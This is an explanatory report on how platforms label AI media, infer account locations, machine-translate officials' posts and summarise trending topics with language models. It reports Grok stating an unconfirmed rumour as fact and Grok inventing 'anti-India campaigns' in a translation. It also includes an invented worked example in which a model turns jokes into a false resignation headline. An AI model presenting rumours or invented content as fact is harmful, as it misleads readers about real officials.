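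Meta told the Oversight Board that it could automatically detect AI only in still images, from their metadata. A video could therefore get the "AI info" label only if the uploader declared the use of AI or Meta's policy staff decided to add the label. The Board pointed out that someone who runs a fake news page will not declare a fake video.

Meta also has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered or invented media that could seriously deceive the public about an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them, after a person has reviewed the post. That should make wrong labels rare, but it also means that a dangerous fake has neither label until somebody passes it to the right team. Nobody passed this post on until the Board took the case. The policy teams then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board disagreed, having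 found other versions, all unlabelled, on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post.

The Board made seven recommendations, most of them about finding and labelling AI content:

- write a separate rule for AI-generated content, covering labels, declarations and the preservation of provenance data
- publish the penalties for failing to declare AI content
- show Content Credentials to users whenever they are available
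- invest in better detection of AI-made images, audio and video, and publish data on its performance
- add provenance data and invisible watermarks to everything that Meta's own AI tools produce
- create ways to apply the two "High Risk" labels much more often, and report how many Meta applies each quarter

The seventh asked Meta to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis itself, without waiting for outside partners to report it.

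Meta replied that it would label the video, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The Board's questions had already led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts behind it. This had removed the original post, so a label could only have helped with copies.

Meta's December 2026 penalty for undeclared AI content partly addresses the Board's concerns, since some members had argued that a label without reduced distribution was not enough for deceptive war footage. But a creator can lift the penalty by declaring the use of AI, so a fake of this kind could in principle be recommended again with an "AI info" label.

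### How many AI pictures get a label

The Board was also concerned that only some of the pictures and videos from Meta's own AI tools had Content Credentials and the proper label. It cited an October 2025 audit in which Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

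In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results also depended on the device that uploaded the file.

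Many of the failures occurred because companies write and read the same information in different places. OpenAI and Google put the digital source type inside a C2PA record, though they use different versions of the standard. Meta's generator writes it into ordinary metadata. LinkedIn appears to read only C2PA, so it detected every image from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest reads both but cannot interpret Google's more complex records, according to IPTC. Each platform therefore missed one generator out of three, which probably explains why both scored 67%.

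Instagram appears to read the ordinary metadata field but not C2PA, but PetaPixel concluded in 2024 that C2PA data from Photoshop triggered Instagram's label. Meta may have changed its system since then, or Instagram may have been reading an ordinary field in the same files all along. Meta has not said exactly which fields it uses, so photographers cannot know in advance which edits will trigger the label.

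IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. If platforms also read both, they would label far more of the AI content that people post openly. They would also find more records of small retouches, so they would need to distinguish created pictures from edited ones. They would still miss fakes made with tools that add no signals.

At Instagram's rate, a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real. If 100 of 1,000 realistic pictures are AI-made, and Instagram labels 14 of those and no real ones, then 86 of the 986 pictures without a label are AI-made. That is 8.7%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. At LinkedIn's rate, the figure would fall to about 3.5%.

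Both audits used only AI-made material, so they measured recall (the share of that material that platforms labelled) and could not show how often platforms label real photographs by mistake. The platforms' own totals of labelled content do not show this either. TikTok's total has passed 3 billion videos, according to the marketing company Makeinfluence.

The best-documented false labels on well-known people's pictures involve Souza and the cricket team rather than a serving government, but a government minister has shared a probable fake. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister posted a video of an attack on Evin prison in Tehran. The Oversight Board noted in its decision that forensic analysis later found the video was probably AI-generated. Israel really had attacked the prison, so an AI label on the post, though correct, might have led some readers to conclude that the attack never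 happened. A useful notice would have had to tell them that the attack was real but the footage probably was not, and none of the four signals can establish both.

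## How account location labels are inferred

Unlike an AI label, which describes one picture, a location label describes whoever runs an account, so a wrong one can cast doubt on everything the account has posted. X shows location in a panel called "About this account", which opens when a reader taps an account's joining date. The panel lists the country or region where X believes the account is based, the app store it connects through, and the number of times its username has changed. When it launched in November 2025, the panel also showed the country where the account was created.

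In *How a Flawed X Feature Sparked False Political Accusations* (St. Denis, 2025), Philip Mai, a social media researcher at Toronto Metropolitan University, describes how the company had long used location internally as one of several data points that helped its safety staff decide whether to ban an account. Readers of the public panel see the location without most of the other evidence.

### From an internet address to a country

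According to its help page, X infers an account's location from "your aggregated IP addresses". An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. It does not contain a country, so a company has to look it up in a database of networks and the places where they seem to operate. X must then combine the results from many connections into a single location.

X has not explained how it infers the location shown on an account's label. TechRadar's *X could show if you're using a VPN* listed which data X would use among the unanswered questions. X's older help page *How to change your country settings* mentions that X may receive location data from GPS and nearby mobile masts, but that page is about a private account setting, not the public label.

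A lookup can at best find where a person's traffic enters the public internet, which may be far from the person. After a Canadian user appeared to be in the United States, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed the error and wrote, "Looks like Starlink threw us off", referring to the satellite internet service, according to NDTV (2025). A VPN, which sends traffic through a server elsewhere, can cause the same error. Mai's account appeared in Germany after he had travelled there and used a VPN.

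Travel alone can make a label wrong. Michigan Public (2025) reported that three NBC journalists found their labels named places they had recently visited. Bier said that such errors should correct themselves in less than 30 days. X has not published its rule. If the label shows the country with the most connections over 30 days, a foreign minister who opens the app 60 times during a five-day summit in Geneva, and once a day at home for the other 25 days, would appear to be based in Switzerland.

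Celebrities and public bodies also hire others to run their accounts. The singer Mariah Carey's account briefly had an Israel label, and some users called for a boycott. The anti-hate group Blue Square Alliance wrote that the label was later attributed to account-management tools. Such a label may correctly locate the software or the agency but still mislead readers about the singer.

The app-store line has a different weakness, because a phone's store account can be registered in a country its owner left years ago. The panel for one man in Gaza read "Connected via United Kingdom App Store", and the Israeli government cited his account as a fake. In a video filmed among tents, he said he had left Gaza only once, to study in London in 2012. He may have opened the store account then, though that is a guess.

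The country at sign-up depends on a single connection, so an unusual one can make it permanently wrong. One user's account appeared to come from Korea because, Bier said, the user had registered through a VPN in 2022. Bier blamed some errors on older accounts on IP ranges that had shifted over time, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Faces Intense Scrutiny* (2025). Networks sell and reassign blocks of addresses, so an address that an American provider used in 2009 may now belong to a Dutch one. If X looked up the old address in a current database, it would get the wrong country.

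### The launch

On the night of Thursday 20 November, X users noticed that they could see their own locations. Some claimed to see other people's too, but Gizmodo could not verify this (*DHS Denies Its X Account Was Based in Israel*). X suspended the feature on Friday night, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel* (2025), and launched it worldwide on Saturday.

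Wrong labels appeared on well-known accounts immediately. Eastern Eye reported that the American author Hank Green was labelled as being in Japan, and Avid, a software company in Massachusetts, as being in Spain. Euronews (2025) found its own official account labelled as being in the United States over the weekend and in France by Tuesday. In India, screenshots showed Ireland as the location of regional accounts of both the governing BJP and the opposition Congress party. ThePrint (2025) could not confirm the BJP screenshot, because the label had changed to India by the time it checked. If both screenshots were real, a shared technical fault seems more likely than two rival parties running regional accounts from Ireland.

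Within hours of the launch, X stopped showing the country where an account was created. According to Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S.*, Bier said this information was "not 100%" for old accounts and promised to fix the remaining "rough edges" by Tuesday. X also began adding a warning mark to accounts that seemed to use a VPN. Social Media Today reported that accounts with a grey check, which marks government accounts, would show no location, which Bier said was to "prevent acts of terrorism against government leaders".

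The warning mark can also be wrong, because X relies on unnamed partners to detect VPNs. A TechloMedia writer got the mark despite never using a VPN on any of three devices (*X's New "Account Based In" Warning Is Confusing Users*).

Bier's accuracy claims vary between reports. *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he promised "nearly 99.99%" on Sunday. Euronews quoted "nearly 99.9%" a day later, and the BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* gave 99%. X did not publish a method for outsiders to check any of these figures.

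The differences look small but matter a great deal, because most accounts are honest about their location. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, started with 261,250 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and showed an interest in its politics. They identified 4,100 eligible accounts that X placed elsewhere. The table shows how many of those could be X's mistakes, if each error moved an American account abroad:

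| Accuracy of the labels | Americans wrongly placed abroad | Share of the 4,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 2,600 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 260 | 6% |
| 99.99% | about 26 | 0.6% |

At 99% accuracy, X's label would be wrong more often than right when it placed an account presented as American in another country. Even when the label was right, the user was not necessarily lying, since some of these people had probably moved and not updated their profiles.

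The VPN mark is not enough to show which location labels are reliable. It appeared on 36% of the accounts that X placed abroad and on 7.6% of a comparison group that X placed in the United States. The location label on an account without the mark may still be wrong.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The most famous wrong label, on the account of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), may never have existed. On Friday, while the feature was appearing and disappearing, users shared images in which the account seemed to have been created in Israel and run from Tel Aviv. One post with such a screenshot got more than 39.7 million views, according to MEAWW's *Is Department of Homeland Security running its official X account from Israel?*. A user called sneedfeeder also posted a screen recording and claimed to have "special access" to the feature, according to Al Bawaba's *Is the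 US Homeland Security X account based in Israel?* (2025).

The department first replied with a meme. On Sunday it wrote that its account "has only ever been run and operated from the United States". Bier called the recording fake and said that no grey-check account had shown a location "at any point" and that the department's account had used only American IP addresses since its creation.

There are good reasons to believe them. X's labels name countries or regions, but the screenshot named a city, and people were already faking these panels as jokes. Gizmodo thought the department was very probably telling the truth but could not rule out a brief glitch. The fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm that the account had ever shown an Israeli location.

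Bier's explanation does not entirely fit what others saw, though. Al Bawaba found a "United States" label on the department's profile on 23 November, and Snopes saw one the next day. The BBC knew of no other US government account with a location. X may have switched the label on to answer the rumour, which would explain why the BBC knew of no others. Either way, a label seen on 23 November does not show what was on the profile on 21 November.

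X's own chatbot, Grok, made things worse by presenting the rumour as fact. When a user asked about it, Grok answered that the feature had briefly placed the account in Tel Aviv, "likely due to IP geolocation or a glitch". X's head of product was denying that this had happened.

If X's labels had been reliable, the screenshot would have been either a forgery or evidence that an American security agency was run from Israel. Because X had admitted errors, it could also have been a genuine picture of a wrong label, which made the forgery, if it was one, much easier to believe. The department's account dates from 2008, and X had said that its labels were unreliable for old accounts. Some users also took the suspension of the feature as a cover-up, and nobody could check the label on the profile while the feature was off.

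### Accusations based on labels

Politicians soon used the labels against each other. In British Columbia, screenshots showed labels placing the accounts of the New Democrats, the Greens and the Conservative caucus outside Canada. A fourth party, OneBC, posted that it was apparently the only one "not subject to foreign influence".

Harman Bhangu, a Conservative member of the provincial legislature, shared a "United States" label from an account linked to protests against logging at Fairy Creek. Bhangu said it meant that foreign activists were shaping debate about the province's land and jobs. St. Denis reported that a screenshot Bhangu reposted left out the exclamation mark X uses to warn that a location may be inaccurate. The warning is easy to crop out because it is a separate symbol beside the label. Wording the label "Possibly United States" would make the doubt harder to remove.

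ThePrint reported that at a press conference on 27 November, a spokesman for India's BJP cited the Irish location label on the Congress party's Maharashtra account as evidence of a foreign campaign.

Israel's foreign ministry treated one of X's inferred location labels as fact when it posted that Motasem Dalloul, a journalist with 196,900 followers, was really in Poland and that reporting from Gaza was "fake & not reliable". Dalloul replied with a video of himself among Gaza's ruined buildings. Many people in Gaza connect through donated eSIMs, digital SIM cards that sometimes route traffic through Europe, which may explain the label.

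### What the labels exposed

The feature did catch misleading accounts. MAGA NATION, with more than 400,000 followers and "America First" in its profile, appeared to be in Eastern Europe, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with over a million followers appeared to be in Nigeria. The BBC found misleading locations among anti-Trump accounts too.

X is blocked in Iran, so ordinary users there need a VPN and usually appear to be abroad. An account whose label shows both an Iranian location and an Iranian app store therefore probably has the unrestricted access that the state reserves for a privileged group. This inference is stronger than most because it needs two separate signals to agree. RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State* reported that several lawmakers who support internet restrictions had such accounts.

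To measure the effect on behaviour, Chuai and colleagues compared the 4,100 accounts that X placed abroad with 4,100 that it placed in the United States, from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after it. Relative to the US accounts, the accounts placed abroad posted 13.1% less after the launch. The fall was 29.2% for accounts placed in Africa and 24.4% for those placed in Asia, with no detectable change for those placed in Europe.

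The researchers think this pattern suggests deliberate deception, because an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. But honest users in Africa and Asia may also have posted less because they expected more abuse once their location was public. Before the launch, the accounts later labeled as abroad posted more scams and cryptocurrency promotion than the others, but had no distinctive party leaning. Reposts and replies per post did not measurably change, perhaps because readers see the location only if they open the profile.

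### Who gets an exemption

Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) objected that X had published locations without meaningful consent. Exiled journalists and activists may be in danger if a hostile government learns where they live, and a VPN warning can draw attention to people trying to hide. Users can show their location as a region instead of a country, but they cannot remove it. The organisation asked X to switch the feature off or let people opt out, and to examine its effects on human rights.

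X fully exempted government accounts from location labels, an exemption Human Rights Watch wanted for everyone. This is a simple and effective safeguard against errors because X shows no country for the exempt accounts. It does not cover every official, though, and Middle East Eye reported that the account of Iran's communications minister showed an Iranian location. Party accounts and news organisations were not exempt either.

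The exemption also makes forgeries harder to disprove. If every grey-check profile had a reliable country label, anyone could have compared the Tel Aviv screenshot with the real page once the feature was back. Instead of inferring a location for these accounts, X could have a person confirm which government each one belongs to and display that country. This would not reveal where a leader is staying, so it would meet X's stated security concern.

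### The feature in 2026

X still infers locations from aggregated IP addresses and shows them on profiles, not beside posts. Users can still choose whether to show their country or region, and choosing a region also makes the app-store line less specific, according to Hackread's *How To Hide Your Location on X (Twitter) by Switching to Region*. The regional option gives dissidents some protection but helps impostors too. Several accounts that Indian users had traced to Pakistan soon changed their label to "South Asia".

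Chuai and colleagues advise platforms to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate an account, not to punish it, and to let users contest wrong locations. X had no country filter of its own in October 2026, but TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026) gave instructions for automatically hiding all accounts labelled with a chosen country. If X assigns the wrong country to a flood agency that has no grey check, people who use such a filter may never see its warnings.

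## How automatic translation changes an official's words

Unlike a wrong location label, automatic translation replaces the words of an official's post. Readers who rely on the translation usually can't check it against the original. People who could check it seldom see it, because an app has little reason to show a Kannada speaker the English version of a Kannada post. The official's staff may therefore learn of an error only when strangers start sharing it.

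### From the original to the reader's screen

Translating a post takes three steps:

1. Software identifies the post's language, which is hardest for short posts, dialects and posts that mix languages.
2. A neural network, trained on large numbers of texts paired with their translations, generates a version in the reader's language. It builds the sentence piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what it has generated so far.
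3. The app displays the result beside the original or in its place.

X began replacing Google Translate with Grok in June 2025, as Social Media Today reported. Users complained that the new translations took the place of the original, whereas the old ones had appeared below it. (The outlet's source for these complaints was a summary by Grok.)

People could not review every automatic translation. In 2022 Meta expected its NLLB translation model to support 25 billion translations a day, according to *Automated Misinformation*. At that volume, one serious error per million translations would mean 25,000 serious errors a day.

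### Why some languages fail more often

Translation models learn from examples, and most languages have few. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, a study from Meta, grouped languages by the number of paired texts available, most of them single sentences. They scored translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. One of Meta's new models got these scores:

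| Paired texts available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |

Scores were lower for translation from English than into it, and many models could interpret a rare language but failed to write it. An English flood warning translated for speakers of a small language may therefore be at greater risk of error than a small country's announcement translated into English.

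About 45 million people spoke Kannada as their first language in the early 2010s, but it is underrepresented in many AI training sets, according to MultiLingual's *Meta Apologizes After Faulty Translation Falsely Announces Indian Minister's Death*. Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, has only a few hundred thousand speakers.

A model trained on poor Dhivehi data can largely fail to interpret a Dhivehi sentence and still translate it into fluent English, because it has trained on so much English. The fluency makes the error harder to notice. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on translated machinery manuals, cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

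*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They read a Spanish message with an English translation, judged the translation and chose the picture that matched the message. In one item, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters" became "Write letters", which matched the wrong picture. People with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not fluent mistranslations. The 63 people with no Spanish noticed neither, although other English speakers had found the same clumsy sentences faulty when asked to judge them as English.

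Neither Meta nor X publishes error rates for the translations its users see, in Kannada, Dhivehi or any other language. Research tests give only a rough idea. In Meta's study, people rated translations on a five-point scale, where a score above 2.5 roughly means that the translation usually keeps the core meaning. For translations from languages with fewer than a million paired texts into better-supported ones, Meta's new model averaged 3.26 and the strongest existing model in the test averaged 2.69. Dhivehi probably has fewer than a million paired texts, but Kannada may have more.

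Translation quality also varies greatly among languages with little data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) found that human raters scored translations from English into Hausa at 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but translations into Fongbe, another West African language, at only 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-4o, one of the leading models in that test, is now old, so current scores may be better.

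### The chief minister's condolences

The actress B. Saroja Devi died on 14 July 2025. The next day, Siddaramaiah's accounts posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to her. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday" and then named the actress without connecting her to the rest of the sentence.

Kannada word order helps to explain the mistake. The main verb comes last, and a descriptive clause comes before the noun it describes, with no word like "who" to mark where the clause begins. Judging from the English versions, the original had roughly this order:

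*Chief Minister Siddaramaiah / yesterday died / multilingual star, senior actress B. Saroja Devi's / mortal remains viewed / last respects paid*

"Yesterday died" comes directly after the chief minister's name but describes the actress, whose name follows it. A Kannada reader can tell this from the verb's ending. If the verb is the usual one, *nidhanarādaru* means that somebody died, while *nidhanarāda*, without the last syllable, means "who died". A model that misses this difference may translate the phrase as a statement that the chief minister died.

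The full stop after the actress's initial may have made this error more likely. Meta's English translation ended a sentence at "B." and began the next with "Took darshan", a phrase for a respectful viewing. If the software also split the Kannada there, the first part would have contained two people and only one verb, "died", and the chief minister's verbs would have been in the second part. This is only an inference. According to The Week, Meta said its translation model had made an error.

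Factly's *CM Siddaramaiah's office didn't announce his death* (2025) reports that Google's translator correctly rendered the same post as saying that the chief minister paid his respects to the actress, so the sentence was not too hard for machine translation in general.

Many readers noticed the broken English in Meta's translation but blamed the chief minister's office for it. A screenshot spread with jokes that the office needed English teachers. The words "Rate this translation" were visible below the text, according to DigitEYE India's *Siddaramaiah's tweet on Saroja Devi's demise translated as he passed away* (2025), but evidently did not make it clear enough that a machine had written it.

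On 16 July K. V. Prabhakar, the chief minister's media adviser, emailed Meta. In the email, which South First (2025) published, he described translation from Kannada to English as "frequently inaccurate and, in some cases, grossly misleading". He asked Meta to suspend the feature for Kannada until it was reliable, and to improve it with help from Kannada language experts.

Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed the problem. But Orie reported that on Friday, 18 July, the English version on Instagram still had the actress, "who passed away yesterday", paying "his last respects". This version correctly identified who had died, but it made her the mourner and left out the chief minister. Meta did not say whether it would suspend Kannada translation, according to the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*.

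DigitEYE India also reported that the chief minister's account deleted the original Facebook post and published a clarification. If so, the office had to delete its own accurate post to remove Meta's false translation.

### Modi's thanks to the Maldives

On 26 January 2026 Mohamed Muizzu, president of the Maldives, congratulated India on its Republic Day. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, thanked him on X the next day in Dhivehi. see.mv (2026), a Maldivian news site, published the original, and the false English appeared in NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*. The table sets parts of the two side by side, though the match in the last row is loose:

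| Modi's Dhivehi, in Latin letters | Meaning | Grok's output |
|---|---|---|
| *Shukuriyyaa, Raees Muizzu* | Thank you, President Muizzu | "Sukuriyya, Raayithun Majlis" |
| *Indiaage 77 vana jumhooree dhuvahuge* | of India's 77th Republic Day | "India's 77th Independence Day celebrations were held in the Maldives" |
| *balaigannan* | I accept (your greetings) | No equivalent |
| *dhe qaumuge rayyithunge manfaa* | the benefit of the two countries' peoples | "the anti-India campaigns of the people" |

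Grok seems to have picked out a few words and generated a false story around them. "Raayithun Majlis" resembles the name of the Maldivian parliament, and *rayyithun*, meaning "people", occurs later in Modi's post. Further on, Grok turned the Dhivehi for "thank you" into the name of a government, the "Sukuriya government", which had supposedly taken part in protests against India.

X did not explain the error, but the protests in the translation may have come from the model's training data. Muizzu took office in 2023 after an "India Out" campaign to expel Indian soldiers, so English articles about the two countries often mention anti-India campaigns. A model that translates Dhivehi poorly might produce words that often appear near "India" and "Maldives" in its training data.

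Users spotted the mistranslation within hours. By 1:34 p.m. Indian time, Republic World's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM Modi's Maldives Post* (2026) had reported that Grok was producing a more accurate version. According to the article, the false version appeared when someone prompted Grok to translate the post. Ten weeks later, X made translation automatic worldwide, so a similar error would now reach people who had not asked for a translation.

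The Indian press then made mistakes of its own. NDTV and the news agency IANS wrote that Modi had extended greetings to Muizzu on India's Republic Day, but he had accepted greetings from Muizzu. NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok Wrongly Translates PM Modi's Maldives Post* (2026) said he wished the people of India happy days ahead, although his good wishes were for the Maldivians. These errors were harmless, but the newsrooms made them while looking specifically for a mistranslation, so human review of a translation needs somebody who can read the original.

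### Misread sentences and invented ones

Almost everything in Meta's sentence about Siddaramaiah came from his post, but the parts were put together wrongly, so a check that only compares words could easily miss the error. Most of Grok's translation had no basis in Modi's post, and anyone who knew some Dhivehi could have seen this at once. But Grok's translation was more fluent than Meta's, so readers who didn't know Dhivehi had no clumsy grammar to make them suspicious.

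Platforms made both kinds of error before they used chatbots for translation. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after a few hours, and according to Haaretz no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. In 2023 Instagram inserted "terrorists" into translations of profiles that contained "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase praising God, according to 404 Media's *Instagram 'Sincerely Apologizes' For Inserting 'Terrorist' Into Palestinian Bio Translations*. Like Grok, Instagram added a word that had no source in the text.

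In January 2020 Facebook translated the name of Xi Jinping, China's leader, as "Mr. Shithole" in English versions of Burmese posts about a state visit. One of the posts was on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, then the head of Myanmar's civilian government. Google Translate got the name right. Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the error and temporarily switched off translation from Burmese to English, according to Global Voices (2020). Five years later, Siddaramaiah's office asked for Kannada translation to be temporarily switched off too.

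### Checking translations automatically

A platform could score each translation before showing it. In quality estimation, a model takes the original and the translation and predicts the score human raters would give, without a human translation for comparison.

*IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on more than 12,000 translated segments. The languages included relatives of Kannada (Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam) and of Dhivehi (Sinhala), but not Kannada or Dhivehi themselves. The best model, CometKiwi-XL, had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with human scores within each language, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to place many bad translations near the bottom of a list, but not to guarantee that any particular translation is right.

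Scores are less useful for comparing languages. The researchers describe a model's score for a segment *x* in language *ℓ* as

*m*(*x*) = *aₗ* + *bₗ* *q*(*x*),

where *q* is the true quality, *b* is how strongly the score responds to it, and *a* is an offset that differs between languages. Suppose *b* is 1 and two translations both have a true quality of 50. If the offset is 0 for Sinhala and 20 for Tamil, the scores are 50 and 70. A platform that hides everything below 60 would then hide the Sinhala translation and show the equally bad Tamil one.

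Across the nine language pairs, CometKiwi-XL's average scores barely tracked the human averages (a correlation of −0.21), while the averages from GPT-5.5, a general language model, tracked them closely (0.94). These figures are uncertain because they come from only nine pairs, but they are a good reason to set a separate threshold for each language. To do that for Dhivehi, a platform would first need Dhivehi speakers to rate a sample of translations.

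Scoring models also penalize some dangerous errors too lightly. Meta's researchers found that when a Swedish sentence about a cucumber was translated as one about a tomato, the translation scored too high because almost everything else was correct. A wrong town in an evacuation notice is the same kind of error. Their metrics did better with obvious inventions, so scoring might have stopped Grok's version of Modi's post if the scoring model could handle Dhivehi.

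Back-translation is easier for people to use. Software translates the English back into Kannada, and the writer compares the result with the original. If Siddaramaiah's staff had done this, they would probably have seen a Kannada sentence announcing his death.

A back-translation can also hide a mistake. INVAR-Agri cites early work in which "tit for tat" came back perfectly after a bad translation, because the second translation reversed the error. *AskQE* (2025) deliberately inserted errors and found that roughly 10% to 13% of the critical ones were no longer recognisable after back-translation.

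The form in which people see the result matters too. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Back-translations improved their decisions, while highlighting suspected errors did not help significantly. A table of questions worked best overall. Software generated questions from the English text and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the Kannada post, one row might have read:

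| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Who died yesterday? | B. Saroja Devi | Siddaramaiah |

A press officer could quickly spot such an error. But even with help, participants in the study were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

Platforms can also use these checks to decide which translations a person should read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used back-translation to rank 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by risk. The 600 riskiest contained 139 of about 207 major errors, while a random 600 would have contained about 41. Reviewers who read only the riskiest 600 would still have missed a third of the major errors. The researchers had deliberately included many risky passages, so the result would not carry over directly to a live platform.

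A simpler score in the same study found slightly more, 147. It combined how unusual the source text was with how much a translation differed from other versions. Platforms could make a similar comparison by running a second translator on posts from official accounts and sending serious disagreements to a human reviewer. This would probably have caught the errors in both the Saroja Devi and Xi Jinping cases, because Google's translations were right where Facebook's were wrong. It would miss errors that both systems make.

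### Switching off, showing the original and asking the author

Switching off translation between two languages that the system handles poorly prevents errors, but readers also lose the correct translations. Many would presumably copy the post into another translator, which may be no better. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites research in which users were uncomfortable when software withheld doubtful translations, which suggests that they prefer a warning. A platform could instead switch off automatic translation only for official accounts in languages where tests show frequent serious errors, and let readers request it with a tap.

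Showing the original first, with the translation below it, takes little effort. It makes clear that the English is not the official's own wording, though it does not help a reader who knows only English find the error. A screenshot would also be more likely to include both versions, so a Kannada speaker could correct the translation. X makes this less likely by showing the translation in place of the original.

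The safest translation of an important post is one that the official's staff have written or approved. In 2016 Facebook introduced a tool that let people who ran Pages write a post in several languages and showed readers the matching version. An approval system would take less work from the office. The platform would show staff its draft in the two or three languages that most of their foreign readers use, and publish it only after they approved it. Siddaramaiah's office could easily have checked the English. Few offices could check thirty languages, so back-translations and question tables would have to cover the other languages.

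Giving officials control over translations is also risky, because a government could publish a threat in its own language and a milder version for foreigners. The platform should therefore label the translation as the author's and keep the original visible.

Approval also takes time, which a flood agency may not have. The agency could instead have people translate its standard warnings in advance, leaving only the place, time and water level to fill in.

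## How language models summarise posts and trending topics

A summary of a trending topic may draw on hundreds of posts by strangers, and its headline may match none of them. This makes it harder to check than a translation, which anyone who reads both languages can compare with the original. An official named in a false headline therefore has no original text to cite when disputing it, and often there is no author to challenge.

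### From a burst of posts to a headline

X's summaries consist of a headline and a one-paragraph explanation that Grok writes from the latest posts, according to Quartz. X has not published the details, but any system of this kind has to do roughly the following:

1. Detect that people are suddenly posting about something.
2. Group the posts that seem to concern the same event.
3. Select some posts from the group.
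4. Put them into a prompt that asks a language model for a summary.
5. Generate a headline and text.
6. Rank the story against others, display it, and replace it as new posts arrive.

A simple way to detect a burst is to compare the number of posts in the past hour, *n*, with the usual number, *m*:

*z* = (*n* − *m*) ÷ √*m*

Here √*m* is roughly the size of ordinary random variation. Suppose 400 posts an hour usually mention Tel Aviv, and a group of accounts adds 600 copies of one false sentence. Then *z* is (1,000 − 400) ÷ 20 = 30, which looks like major news. If the software counted identical texts only once, *n* would be 401 and *z* would be 0.05, so the topic would not trend. But people also copy genuine news alerts, so the software would detect some real events a little later.

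Platforms usually group posts using embeddings, the lists of numbers they also use to match pictures. "The minister has resigned" and "The minister has not resigned" share most of their words, so they will probably end up in the same group. Grouping can also merge two separate stories. In October 2025 X published a summary that attributed a policy of Nagahama, a smaller Japanese city, to Kyoto, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Kyoto City Spread on X* (2025). X may have merged posts about the two cities, but the mistake could have had another cause. X deleted the summary and apologised after Kyoto's city government complained.

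Software that selects the most popular posts will pick up many jokes, because people share jokes. The prompt may also leave out signs that a post was a joke, such as a parody account's name or the replies underneath. A prompt for a news headline will usually produce one even when there is no news. A better prompt would let the model return "no confirmed event", in which case the platform would show no headline.

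### Five posts and one false headline

In this invented example, software has selected five posts about an energy minister called Halden, the day after a blackout:

| | Author | Post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporter | "Energy minister Halden left cabinet early. Her office gave no reason." | True report |
| 2 | Opposition politician | "Halden should resign over the blackout." | Demand |
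| 3 | Blogger | "Hearing Halden may be on her way out. Can't confirm." | Rumour |
| 4 | Comedian | "Halden resigns to spend more time with her candles." | Joke |
| 5 | Parody account | "BREAKING: Halden is out. So are the lights." | Joke |

The model produces the headline "Energy Minister Halden Resigns Over Blackout" and the text "Halden resigned on Tuesday evening after leaving a cabinet meeting early." Almost every part of this has a source:

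| Part of the summary | Source | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Halden resigned | Posts 4 and 5 | The model treated jokes as reports |
| The blackout was the reason | Post 2 | The model turned a politician's demand into the cause of an event |
| No sign of doubt | Post 3 | The model dropped "may" and "can't confirm" |
| It happened on Tuesday evening | None | The model invented the time |
| Halden left cabinet early | Post 1 | None |

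The same five posts would have supported a true headline, "Opposition Politician Calls on Halden to Resign".

To measure faithfulness, evaluators often split a summary into separate claims and calculate the share that the source supports. This summary contains five claims: Halden is energy minister, she left cabinet early, she resigned, she did so over the blackout, and it happened on Tuesday evening. The source properly supports only the first two, so the score is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. If the model added five accurate details about the blackout, the score would rise to 70%, even though the summary would still include the false claim that Halden resigned.

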